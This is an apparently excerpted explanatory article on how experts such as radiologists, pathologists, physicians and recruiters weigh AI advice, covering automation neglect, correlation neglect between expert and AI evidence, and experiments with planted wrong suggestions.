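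The measured weight of advice also depends on how researchers average it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, received a recommendation and could then revise their forecast. A company's AI had the lowest average weight, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. But in a regression that pooled all the rounds, the company's AI had the highest weight, at 0.65, compared with 0.55 for each of the other two.

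The regression gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose someone moves 1 unit towards advice that is 10 units away, and 40 units towards advice that is 50 units away. The two weights, 0.1 and 0.8, average 0.45, but the regression gives 0.77. Both figures are correct, but they could lead managers who see only one of them to opposite conclusions about which source people follow most. The differences may also be due to chance, since the regression's 95% confidence interval for the human expert runs from 0.37 to 0.71.

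The measure can also be distorted when the advice is close to the person's starting estimate. Someone who starts at 50, receives advice of 51 and ends at 53 has a weight of 3. To limit such distortions, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* excludes advice less than five units from the starting estimate when it calculates the average, and it sets weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. In the radiology example, this cap would give the same weight to a radiologist who copied the AI's 90% and one who correctly went to 94%.

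### Rates of accepting right and wrong advice

When people choose between options instead of giving a number, researchers usually measure how often they accept the advice. The crudest measure is how often the final answer matches the AI's, but a competent person and a competent AI will often agree even when the advice has no influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts how often people switch or keep their answer when their first answer and the AI's differ and one of the two is right. Researchers can do this only if they record a first answer before showing the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

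The result is a rate of accepting right advice and a rate of accepting wrong advice. Either rate alone can mislead, because a person can score a perfect 100% on right advice by accepting everything, or a perfect 0% on wrong advice by rejecting everything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, to turn the two rates into measures of how well someone tells right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general.

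Suppose a selective doctor accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, while a trusting doctor accepts 90% and 59%. In signal detection terms, they are equally good at telling correct advice from wrong, and the trusting doctor is just more willing to accept advice.

Which doctor does better depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the doctor. Suppose each doctor alone is right in 60% of cases and the AI in 80%, with independent errors. Doctor and AI are both right in 48% of cases, only the AI in 32%, and only the doctor in 12%. The selective doctor is right in 48 + 0.7 × 32 + 0.7 × 12 = 78.8% of cases. The trusting doctor is right in 48 + 0.9 × 32 + 0.41 × 12 = 81.7%, despite accepting almost twice as much of the wrong advice. If the doctors are right in 80% of cases and the AI in 60%, the selective doctor still gets 78.8%, but the trusting doctor falls to about 72%.

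A hospital that judged its doctors only by how much wrong advice they accepted would prefer the selective doctor in both situations. If it judged them only by their final accuracy, it couldn't tell whether they had improved by getting better at telling good advice from bad or by accepting more advice, which matters if a worse AI later replaces the current one.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them made people follow the advice more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. The participants became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Measuring only how often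 they accepted right advice would have made this look like an improvement.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction by measuring how much each kind of error worsens results. It compares people's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and divides the shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and a loss from failing to tell when to follow it. Telling staff to put more or less trust in the AI can reduce only the first loss.

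### When people do not weigh advice as evidence

The Grether equation assumes that people treat the AI's output as evidence of a certain strength, then give it too much or too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues checked this assumption with a more flexible, curved version of the equation, which gave similar results. They also considered whether radiologists simply report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease. They ruled this out because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

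In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) report an experiment in which the equation does much worse. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown process that produces the AI's advice.) They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. They kept their first answer in 78.6% of the 60,252 cases.

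Fitted to these data, the Grether equation gives a *b* of 0.51 and a *d* of 0.78, which is automation neglect by the usual definition. Sorting the revisions by people's starting beliefs reveals a problem. The table shows the change in belief, in percentage points, after the message "More likely Over 21". The observed figures are averages for people who started at 10% or below (2.5% on average), between 40% and 50%, and at 90% or above. The other columns apply each rule to one typical starting belief, using the parameters that Kovach and colleagues estimated. The Bayes' rule column assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the participant's.

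| Starting belief | Bayes' rule | Grether equation | Contraction Rule | Inertial Updating | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +4 | +7 | +25 | +27 | +29 |
| 45% | +24 | +17 | +12 | +3 | +8 |
| 95% | +3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | less than 1 |

People who were almost sure that the person was under 21 moved far too much. Even someone who started at 10%, the highest starting estimate in that group, should have gone only to 23%, but the group's average final answer was 32%. People who were undecided moved far too little, so the figure of 0.51 averages an overreaction and an underreaction.

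Two rules that don't use likelihood ratios come closer to people's actual answers. Under the Contraction Rule, people associate each message with a typical belief and move a fixed share of the way towards it. For "More likely Over 21", the estimated typical belief is 85% and the share is 30%, so someone at 45% moves 12 points, to 57%. Under weighted Inertial Updating, people take the message to mean "at least 50%". Anyone already at 50% or above keeps their answer, which explains why so many answers stayed the same. Anyone below 50% moves 56% of the way there.

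On average, both rules captured about 91% of the predictable variation in final beliefs, compared with 42% for the Grether equation. Inertial Updating did this with one parameter, while the Grether equation used three. But when Kovach and colleagues compared how well all three fit each participant, the Grether equation fit best for 38% of participants, a larger share than either of the other two.

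One defence of the equation is that the Bayes column assumes independence, whereas the AI's evidence might be stronger or weaker for some faces than for others. Kovach and colleagues agree that, without this assumption, some likelihood ratio can justify almost any revision. The exception is a starting belief of exactly 0% or 100%, which no evidence can change under Bayes' rule, yet participants often moved away from these extremes. Someone who drags a slider to 0% may only mean "very unlikely", but the two rival rules still fitted better after Kovach and colleagues allowed for that. Participants may also have looked at a face again when the AI contradicted them. Part of the revision would then come from that second look, but *b* would include it in the weight given to the AI.

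The participants were lay people reacting to a short verbal recommendation, whereas the radiologists were professionals who saw probabilities, so the experiment doesn't overturn the estimate of 0.26. Kovach and colleagues re-examined the radiologists' data and found suggestive evidence of a similar pattern. When the AI's probability was above 66% or below 33%, radiologists changed their assessments more if it contradicted a confident opinion than if they had been undecided.

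If radiologists behave this way, *b* is an average over a particular set of cases, not a fixed trait. Measured *b* could be higher at a hospital where the AI often contradicts confident radiologists than at one where it mostly advises undecided ones, even if the radiologists at both follow the same rule.

Someone who follows the inertial rule never works out how informative the AI's output is, and only checks whether it is compatible with what they already believe. The word "neglect" also fits this behavior poorly, because it suggests that people know how informative the output is and then discount it. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how accurate the AI was and how often it was right for people over and under 21. Those participants revised their answers in much the same way as the rest.

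The participants still missed most of the accuracy they could have gained from the AI. Its recommendations were right 76.3% of the time, while their own answers were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. "Neglect" fairly describes that result, but it is doubtful that it describes what people were thinking. A hospital that measures its own radiologists should plot their revisions against both their starting opinion and the AI's output before summarizing those revisions as a single *b*.

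## When the expert and the AI rely on the same evidence

Automation neglect means radiologists gain less from the AI's predictions than they could, but it can't explain why those predictions made some of their readings worse. A better explanation starts with the radiologists and the AI using the same X-ray.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose a radiologist flags 80 of every 100 patients who have pneumonia and 20 of every 100 who don't, and an AI flags the same shares. If their mistakes are independent, both flag 64 of the 100 sick patients (80% of 80) and 4 of the 100 healthy ones (20% of 20). They are then sixteen times as likely to both flag a sick patient as a healthy one.

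Now suppose the radiologist and the AI rely on the same cloudy patches. A patch that misleads the radiologist often misleads the AI too, so 12 of the healthy patients and 72 of the sick ones get flags from both. Each is as accurate as before, but a double flag is now only six times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones.

The radiologist's flag multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. The AI's agreement multiplies them by another four if the AI's mistakes are independent of the radiologist's, but only by 1.5 if their mistakes overlap. If one patient in five has pneumonia, the radiologist's flag raises the probability from 20% to 50%. The AI's agreement should then raise it to 80% with independent mistakes and to 60% with overlapping ones. If the AI doesn't flag the patient, the probability falls back to 20% in both cases, so in this example the overlap reduces the weight the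 AI's agreement should get but not the weight of its disagreement.

Agarwal and colleagues define signal dependence neglect by comparing two likelihood ratios for the same AI output. Here *s* is the AI's output and *h* is everything the radiologist already knows about the patient:

ratio that allows for overlap = P(*s* given disease and *h*) / P(*s* given no disease and *h*)

ratio that ignores overlap = P(*s* given disease) / P(*s* given no disease)

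A radiologist with signal dependence neglect uses the ratio that ignores overlap (4 in the example) instead of the correct one (1.5). This error changes the quantity that *b* multiplies in the Grether equation but not *b* itself, so a radiologist can make it even when both weights are 1.

Economists had already studied a narrower version of this problem, called correlation neglect. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found that many people count repeated information twice, which makes their beliefs swing too much. On a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median was 0.68 among people who received correlated information and 0.05 among those who received independent information. With higher stakes the median was still 0.65, but in a simpler version of the task it fell to 0.00. People can evidently allow for overlap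 when it is easy to see, but a radiologist who sees only "80%" on a screen can't tell which parts of the image produced that number.

But people don't always double-count overlapping sources. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones.

### Why underweighting alone does no harm

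Suppose a hospital treats patients whose probability of pneumonia exceeds 70%. A radiologist who puts a patient at 50% gives that opinion full weight (*d* = 1) but gives the AI half the proper weight (*b* = 0.5). If the AI's output should multiply the odds by nine, after allowing for the evidence they share, the correct probability is 90%. At half weight, the radiologist multiplies the odds by three, the square root of nine, and reaches 75%. Both probabilities exceed 70%, so the radiologist treats the patient, as a perfect reasoner would.

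If the output multiplies the odds by only four, the correct probability is 80%, but the radiologist raises their estimate only to 67% and doesn't treat. This wastes the AI's advice, though the radiologist wouldn't have treated the patient without it either.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any treatment threshold and any combination of evidence, the AI changes this radiologist's decision only when it would also change a perfect reasoner's. On average these changes can only help, although some will turn out badly because a patient with a 90% chance of pneumonia may not have it.

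The proof requires *d* to equal 1, but the estimate for the radiologists was 0.88. Someone who discounts their own opinion (*d* below 1) can be worse off with the AI. If the threshold for treatment is 70%, a radiologist who starts at 71% and receives a completely uninformative prediction would end up at 69% and withhold treatment. But with the estimated weights, this can happen only to patients whom the radiologist initially puts between 70% and about 73%, which is too narrow a range to explain much of the harm in the experiment.

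### Too far, or in the wrong direction

A radiologist who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's can adjust too far. If the radiologist puts the flagged patient at 50% and the AI agrees with the flag, the correct probability is 60%, but this radiologist goes to 80% and treats. Without the AI, the radiologist would correctly have decided not to treat. Automation neglect would partly offset the error here, because a radiologist who gave the AI's advice half weight would reach only 67% and still not treat.

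Giving the AI too little weight doesn't cancel the error of ignoring shared evidence when that error moves the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding, the radiologist estimates a 70% chance that a patient has it because of a bright patch, and the AI estimates 40%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the finding, because it is twice the base rate. But the AI processed the same bright patch, and it would usually have given a higher number if the finding were real. For this patient, its estimate is therefore evidence against the finding, and the radiologist should go below 70%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap goes up to 86% instead. Giving the AI half weight lowers that to 79%, which is still too high.

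This could explain why uncertain predictions were most harmful in the radiology experiment. The two broad findings were present in only 14.7% of cases, so even a prediction of 30% looks like evidence for a finding. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average estimate was higher with the AI than without it. By Agarwal and colleagues' estimates, the average would have fallen if the radiologists had reasoned perfectly, or if their only error had been automation neglect.

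### The evidence from the radiologists

The overlap is visible in the readings that radiologists made without seeing the AI's predictions. Among patients for whom the expert panel had reached the same verdict, radiologists gave higher probabilities when the AI's prediction was higher, which would not happen if their readings were independent of the AI's.

Of the three versions of the Grether equation tested, the one in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted their answers best. It also fitted best when Agarwal and colleagues pooled all the findings with AI predictions, and when they used only the overall judgement of whether the patient was abnormal. They had not registered this comparison in advance, and radiologists may allow for some of the overlap in a way that none of the three versions captures.

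Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the cases by how a person who ignores overlap would adjust. The table shows how much the radiologists' error changed with the AI, and the change that each account of their behaviour predicts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Adjustment by someone who ignores overlap | Share of cases | Observed | Perfect reasoner | Automation neglect only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
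| Right direction, not too far (gain) | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far (ambiguous) | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction (loss) | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |

The observed changes, weighted by each group's share of the cases, average about +0.002, close to the overall effect of the AI. A large gain on a quarter of the cases offset smaller losses on the rest.

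Automation neglect alone predicts an improvement in every group, which is wrong for three quarters of the cases. The account that includes both errors predicts the right direction in all three groups, but less than a fifth of the observed gain in the top row. Part of that gain may not be due to the AI, because unusually poor readings often fall in the top row and tend to improve on a second attempt anyway.

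The losses in the bottom row are harder to explain, because a second reading should have improved those cases too. The measure of error can penalise a correct adjustment. If 30% of a group of patients have a finding, raising the estimate for each patient from 5% to the correct 30% increases the average error from 0.32 to 0.42. But this doesn't account for the radiologists' loss, because a perfect reasoner's error on the same measure would have fallen by 0.085 in the bottom row.

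### How much overlap it takes to do harm

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate when an expert who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's does worse with the AI than without it. In their model, the expert estimates a number, such as the severity of a disease, and the loss is the average squared error. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so more precise evidence means smaller errors.

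Suppose what everyone knows beforehand has a precision of 1, and the expert's evidence and the AI's each have a precision of 2. The precisions of independent sources add, so the expert alone and the AI alone each have a precision of 3 and a loss of 1/3, or 0.33. If the expert's evidence and the AI's were independent, the two together would have a precision of 5 and a loss of 0.20.

In the model, evidence consists of many small cues. The overlap parameter, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the expert already has. If the AI uses twenty cues and the expert already has ten of them, λ is 0.5. λ also equals the covariance between the expert's errors and the AI's, divided by the variance of the expert's errors.

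An expert who ignores the overlap gives a weight of 1/5 to prior knowledge, 2/5 to their own evidence and 2/5 to the AI's. With independent errors, this would give the loss of 0.20. Shared cues make the errors move together, which adds 2 × 2/5 × 2/5 × the covariance. Since the variance of the expert's errors is 1/2, the covariance is λ/2, and the result is:

loss with the AI = 0.20 + 0.16λ

This exceeds the expert's own loss of 0.33 when λ is above about 0.83. The table compares this expert with one who allows for the overlap perfectly.

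| Overlap (λ) | Loss when allowing for overlap | Loss when ignoring overlap | Loss without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.333 |
| 0.83 | 0.314 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.322 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.333 |

At an overlap of 0.5, ignoring the overlap adds only 0.007 to the loss. Most of the lost benefit comes from the AI having less new evidence to offer, which careful reasoning can't fix. A weaker AI starts to do harm at a lower overlap. If its precision were 0.5 instead of 2, it would do harm above an overlap of about 0.58. Below an overlap of 0.5, the AI helps however weak it is.

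*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds a trust parameter, which works like *b* when *d* is 1. For someone who ignores overlap completely, the AI can reduce accuracy only if λ exceeds 1 minus half the trust parameter. That threshold is 0.5 for someone who gives the AI full weight, and 0.87 for someone with the radiologists' estimated *b* of 0.26. Persuading experts to trust a weak and redundant AI more could therefore make them less accurate.

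In this version, the AI does harm only if it is also weaker than the expert. Double-counting makes people too confident, but if they were already on the right side of 50%, extra confidence keeps them there. This result assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that people decide at 50%. With a treatment threshold of 70%, as in the earlier example, overconfidence can change the decision.

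Kong and colleagues also estimated the overlap in data from ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with an AI. The overlap was only 0.07 with GPT-4o and 0.13 with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. It was about 0.20 for mathematics and close to zero for moral reasoning. The workers took some of the overlap into account, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data how much. They gave the AI only about a quarter of the proper weight, so underweighting was a much bigger problem than double-counting. Kong and colleagues suggest making the same estimate for the radiologists but don't do so. The overlap is probably much larger there, since the radiologist and the AI both read the same image.

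### Training the AI on what experts miss

Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, suggested changing the AI instead of the expert. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), he proposed training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. A developer could collect radiologists' unaided readings and train the AI to predict what those readings get wrong. The AI's output would then overlap less with what the radiologist already knows, so it would be less of a mistake for the radiologist to treat it as independent evidence.

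The support for this idea is mathematical. Kong and colleagues prove that reducing overlap makes people who ignore it more accurate, even if the AI becomes no more accurate. Amin and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner benefits too, because more of the AI's evidence is new. In the worked example, cutting the overlap from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.344 to 0.280. An AI with half the precision but an overlap of only 0.2 would lower the loss slightly further, to 0.275. The AI that is most accurate on its own may therefore not be the best assistant for a hospital to buy.

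Making the AI more accurate in the usual way may not reduce the overlap. If a better model uses more cues drawn at random from the same pool, it gains new and redundant cues in the same proportion as before, so λ stays about the same.

None of these researchers has tested an AI trained to fill experts' gaps. Radiologists miss different things, so an AI trained on the average radiologist's mistakes could still be redundant for some of them. Radiologists might also change what they look for once they know what the AI covers. Training an AI this way also doesn't correct automation neglect. A radiologist who gives the AI a quarter of the proper weight loses little if the AI is redundant, but wastes most of the evidence if it is new.

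## Detecting uncritical acceptance of wrong advice

On average, the radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave the AI's predictions far less weight than they warranted. In some cases, though, a radiologist may still have dropped a correct diagnosis because the AI disagreed. To find such cases, researchers need to know exactly when the advice is wrong, which is easiest if they introduce the errors themselves.

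### Planting errors

In the standard test, experts answer a set of cases alone, then answer them again with advice, some of which the researchers have falsified. The researchers count how often an expert abandons a right answer for wrong advice. Medical researchers call this an accepted negative consultation. Researchers should also count positive consultations, in which right advice corrects a wrong first answer.

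The same behaviour can produce very different percentages, depending on which cases are counted. Suppose a doctor reads 100 cases, the advice is wrong in 20 of them, and the doctor's first answer was right in 15 of those 20. If the doctor gives up 6 of these right answers, those 6 are 6% of all cases, 30% of the cases with wrong advice and 40% of the cases where wrong advice could do damage.

Some researchers use a looser measure that ignores the first answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with radiology residents, scores a response as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This measure may include residents who would have reached the same wrong answer without the AI.

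Even a recorded switch doesn't prove that the expert deferred to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports why radiology residents changed their ratings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They were split fairly evenly among those who had overlooked something that the AI highlighted, those who trusted the AI more than their first judgement, and those with other or unclear reasons. A careful reader should look at the image again, but doing so can produce the same switch as blind trust.

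Planted errors have to be frequent, or the test takes too long. A radiologist would have to read 400 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions at an error rate of 3%, but only 40 at a rate of 30%. However, participants who notice several errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the test underestimates how often they accept wrong advice. Those who don't notice may treat the AI like a good commercial product, whose advice is often right to follow. On a yes-or-no question, a doctor who is right 80% of the time should defer in every disagreement to an AI that is right 97% of the time, but not to one that is right 70% of the time, if their errors are independent.

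Test sets also tend to contain too much disease. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms given to radiologists came from women with cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), ordinary reading detected cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. If an AI is twenty times as likely to flag a woman with cancer as one without, a flagged woman has a 95% chance of cancer in the test set and about a 9% chance at the screening rate. A radiologist who accepts a false warning in the test set may therefore be reasoning well.

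Participants who are told that some of the advice is wrong may check it more carefully than they would on a busy day, while those who are told nothing can assume that someone has already validated the AI. Warnings don't always work, though. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice despite being told that the system was unreliable.

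### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were deliberately wrong.

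Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for inexperienced ones 79.7% and 19.8%. The inexperienced group was the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Fear of legal liability could also encourage errors in that direction.

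The very experienced radiologists' fall from 82.3% to 45.5% compares two sets of mammograms, not the same radiologists' answers before and after advice, because Dratsch and colleagues had no readings without the AI. If these radiologists would have rated 65% correctly on their own in both sets, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. If the twelve mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by less. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* (2023), the group had only five members, who averaged almost eleven years of mammography experience. The eleven inexperienced radiologists averaged five months, and their median ratings were nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill.

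Even taken at face value, the two percentages for the very experienced group imply an overall accuracy of 71% when 30% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, and 81% when 3% are. These are 11 points and 1 point lower than with an AI that is always right. The 1-point loss would be larger if radiologists stopped checking an AI that was almost never wrong, but an experiment with forty mammograms can't show whether they would. Sánchez, who includes the mammography experiment in a critical review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't yet establish how large or lasting the effect is.

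*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the missing comparison. Nine readers examined twenty brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group made only thirty such readings under each condition, so this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers. It is still a reason not to attribute the whole fall among the very experienced mammography readers to the wrong suggestions.

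### Pathologists, anchoring and time pressure

Researchers can also use the mistakes of a real AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged twenty images alone and, two weeks later, the same twenty with an AI's estimates. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because the images came from different collections.

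An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, or 7%, an expert moved from the right side to the wrong one in line with the AI. In 29 readings, an expert given the AI's advice moved from the wrong side to the right one. Harmful switches slightly outnumbered helpful ones, but the experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

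The 7% is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that experts accepted must be higher. But some of the 38 switches may be unrelated to the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one week and 23% two weeks later has crossed the threshold through ordinary inconsistency. No group judged the images twice without AI, so how often this happens is unknown.

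Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a person's later estimates towards it, even if it isn't informative. They fitted an equation that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's estimate, with a weight of 0.44. They interpret the AI's weight as evidence of anchoring, but it can't establish that alone, because someone who combined the two estimates perfectly would also move towards the AI's whenever it added information.

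In readings where the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, the measured weight on the AI's advice was 0.74. When it was further away, the weight was 0.30. So the experts could partly tell good advice from bad, but bad advice still moved them. The 0.74 is probably too high, since poor first estimates tend to improve on a second attempt even without advice.

For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds per image. They made harmful switches in 19 of 280 readings both with and without the countdown. The countdown increased the AI's weight in the equation from 0.41 to 0.48 and caused a statistically significant rise in a separate measure of reliance, from 0.48 to 0.54.

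Some of that extra reliance was sensible, because hurried experts were less accurate on their own. Their average error was 15.3 points, compared with 13.6 without time pressure. With the AI, time pressure raised the average error only from 11.7 to 12.2. But when experts abandoned a correct answer, the average error was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. Each group had only 19 of these errors, and their sizes varied widely, so the difference in severity could easily be chance.

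### Wrong labels and patients' outcomes

A pathologist who accepts a bad estimate may never learn that it was bad. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would stop following an AI if they saw each patient's outcome immediately.

In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant saw sixty fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless.

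At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
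| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, since they knew nothing else about the patients. Their mistake was adjusting so little after seeing sixty outcomes. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability and their general attitude to AI had no detectable effect on how often they treated patients.

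Physicians could not easily learn that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with the "high" label and 17 with the "low" label, so few that chance could easily produce a gap of 14 percentage points between the two recovery rates. A physician who firmly believed the labels at the start could therefore still partly believe them at the end. Following the labels also left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so physicians had little evidence of how that group fared without the drug.

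Chance is a weaker explanation for the ratings in the second experiment. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and on average the same share of both groups recovered. Yet physicians gave the useless drug nearly the same ratings as the effective one. They may have judged the drug by the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments, and ignored the patients who recovered without it. That would explain the high ratings, but not the difference in ratings between the labels.

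Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through an online platform and relied on their self-reported profession. The patients had no symptoms or history that could have contradicted the AI. The instructions didn't mention whether anyone had validated the labels. Vinas and colleagues think physicians might have taken the outcomes more seriously if they had known the AI was experimental.

### Not looking in the first place

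People can also accept wrong advice because they have stopped examining the case, which differs from giving the advice too much weight. A radiologist who barely glances at an X-ray has almost no evidence of their own, so they will follow the AI even if they weigh the two opinions correctly. If they made a mistake, it was deciding not to examine the X-ray closely.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to show how a better AI could lead to worse decisions this way. A recruiter can follow the AI without effort or study an application, which takes effort but guarantees the right decision. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort subtracts 0.2, so studying is worth 0.8. If the AI has a 75% chance of being right about a candidate, the recruiter studies the application and is always right. If it has an 85% chance, the recruiter follows it and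 is wrong 15% of the time. The recruiter's choice is sensible in both cases, but the employer gets worse decisions with the better AI.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 applications for a job requiring mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so he knew who was above the required level. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

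| AI | Decisions matching the AI | Correct decisions | Change in time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – (average 20.2 seconds) |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | +10.0 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | −1.4 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | −1.4 seconds |

The recruiters with the 85% AI were slightly less likely to decide correctly than those with the 75% AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's headline result comes from a second measure, which scores each decision from 1 to 10 and gives more credit for confident right answers. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher on this scale (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

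The evidence on effort is also less clear than the title suggests. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, and there was no detectable difference in how often they clicked to reveal information. Recruiters with the 75% AI took ten seconds longer. Perhaps the better AI prevented useful extra effort, or perhaps the weaker AI gave recruiters more disagreements to think through.

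Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have caused the difference between the groups' results. Collins also objects to the lesson that employers might want a worse AI, because the 85% AI alone would have been right more often than the recruiters who used it. They lowered accuracy by about eleven points by overruling it too much.

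The recruiters' behaviour supports Collins on this. Someone who is right 72.3% of the time and never looks at the AI, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would still match an AI that is right 75% of the time in about 61% of decisions, and one that is right 85% of the time in about 66%. The recruiters matched the weaker AI less often than this, and the stronger one only somewhat more often. Even those who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time went against it in about 15% of decisions. Some recruiters may have accepted the AI's advice uncritically, but many others rejected advice they should have followed.

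Reduced effort is easy to miss in a before-and-after test, because asking experts for a first answer forces them to examine the case. To detect it, researchers have to show the advice from the start, as Dell'Acqua did, and measure how closely experts examine the case.

### How neglect and uncritical acceptance fit together

A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight can still accept wrong advice, and so can one who gives it the much lower weight estimated in the X-ray experiment. Suppose an AI wrongly gives 100 healthy patients an 80% chance of pneumonia, and its output, at full weight, multiplies the odds by eight. Before seeing that output, a radiologist puts thirty of the patients at 40% and seventy at 20%. Giving the AI a weight of 0.26 and the first opinion full weight raises these estimates to 53% and 30%. If the radiologist treats anyone above 50%, the thirty patients are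 treated, which means accepting 30% of the wrong advice. With full weight on the AI, the radiologist would have treated all 100.

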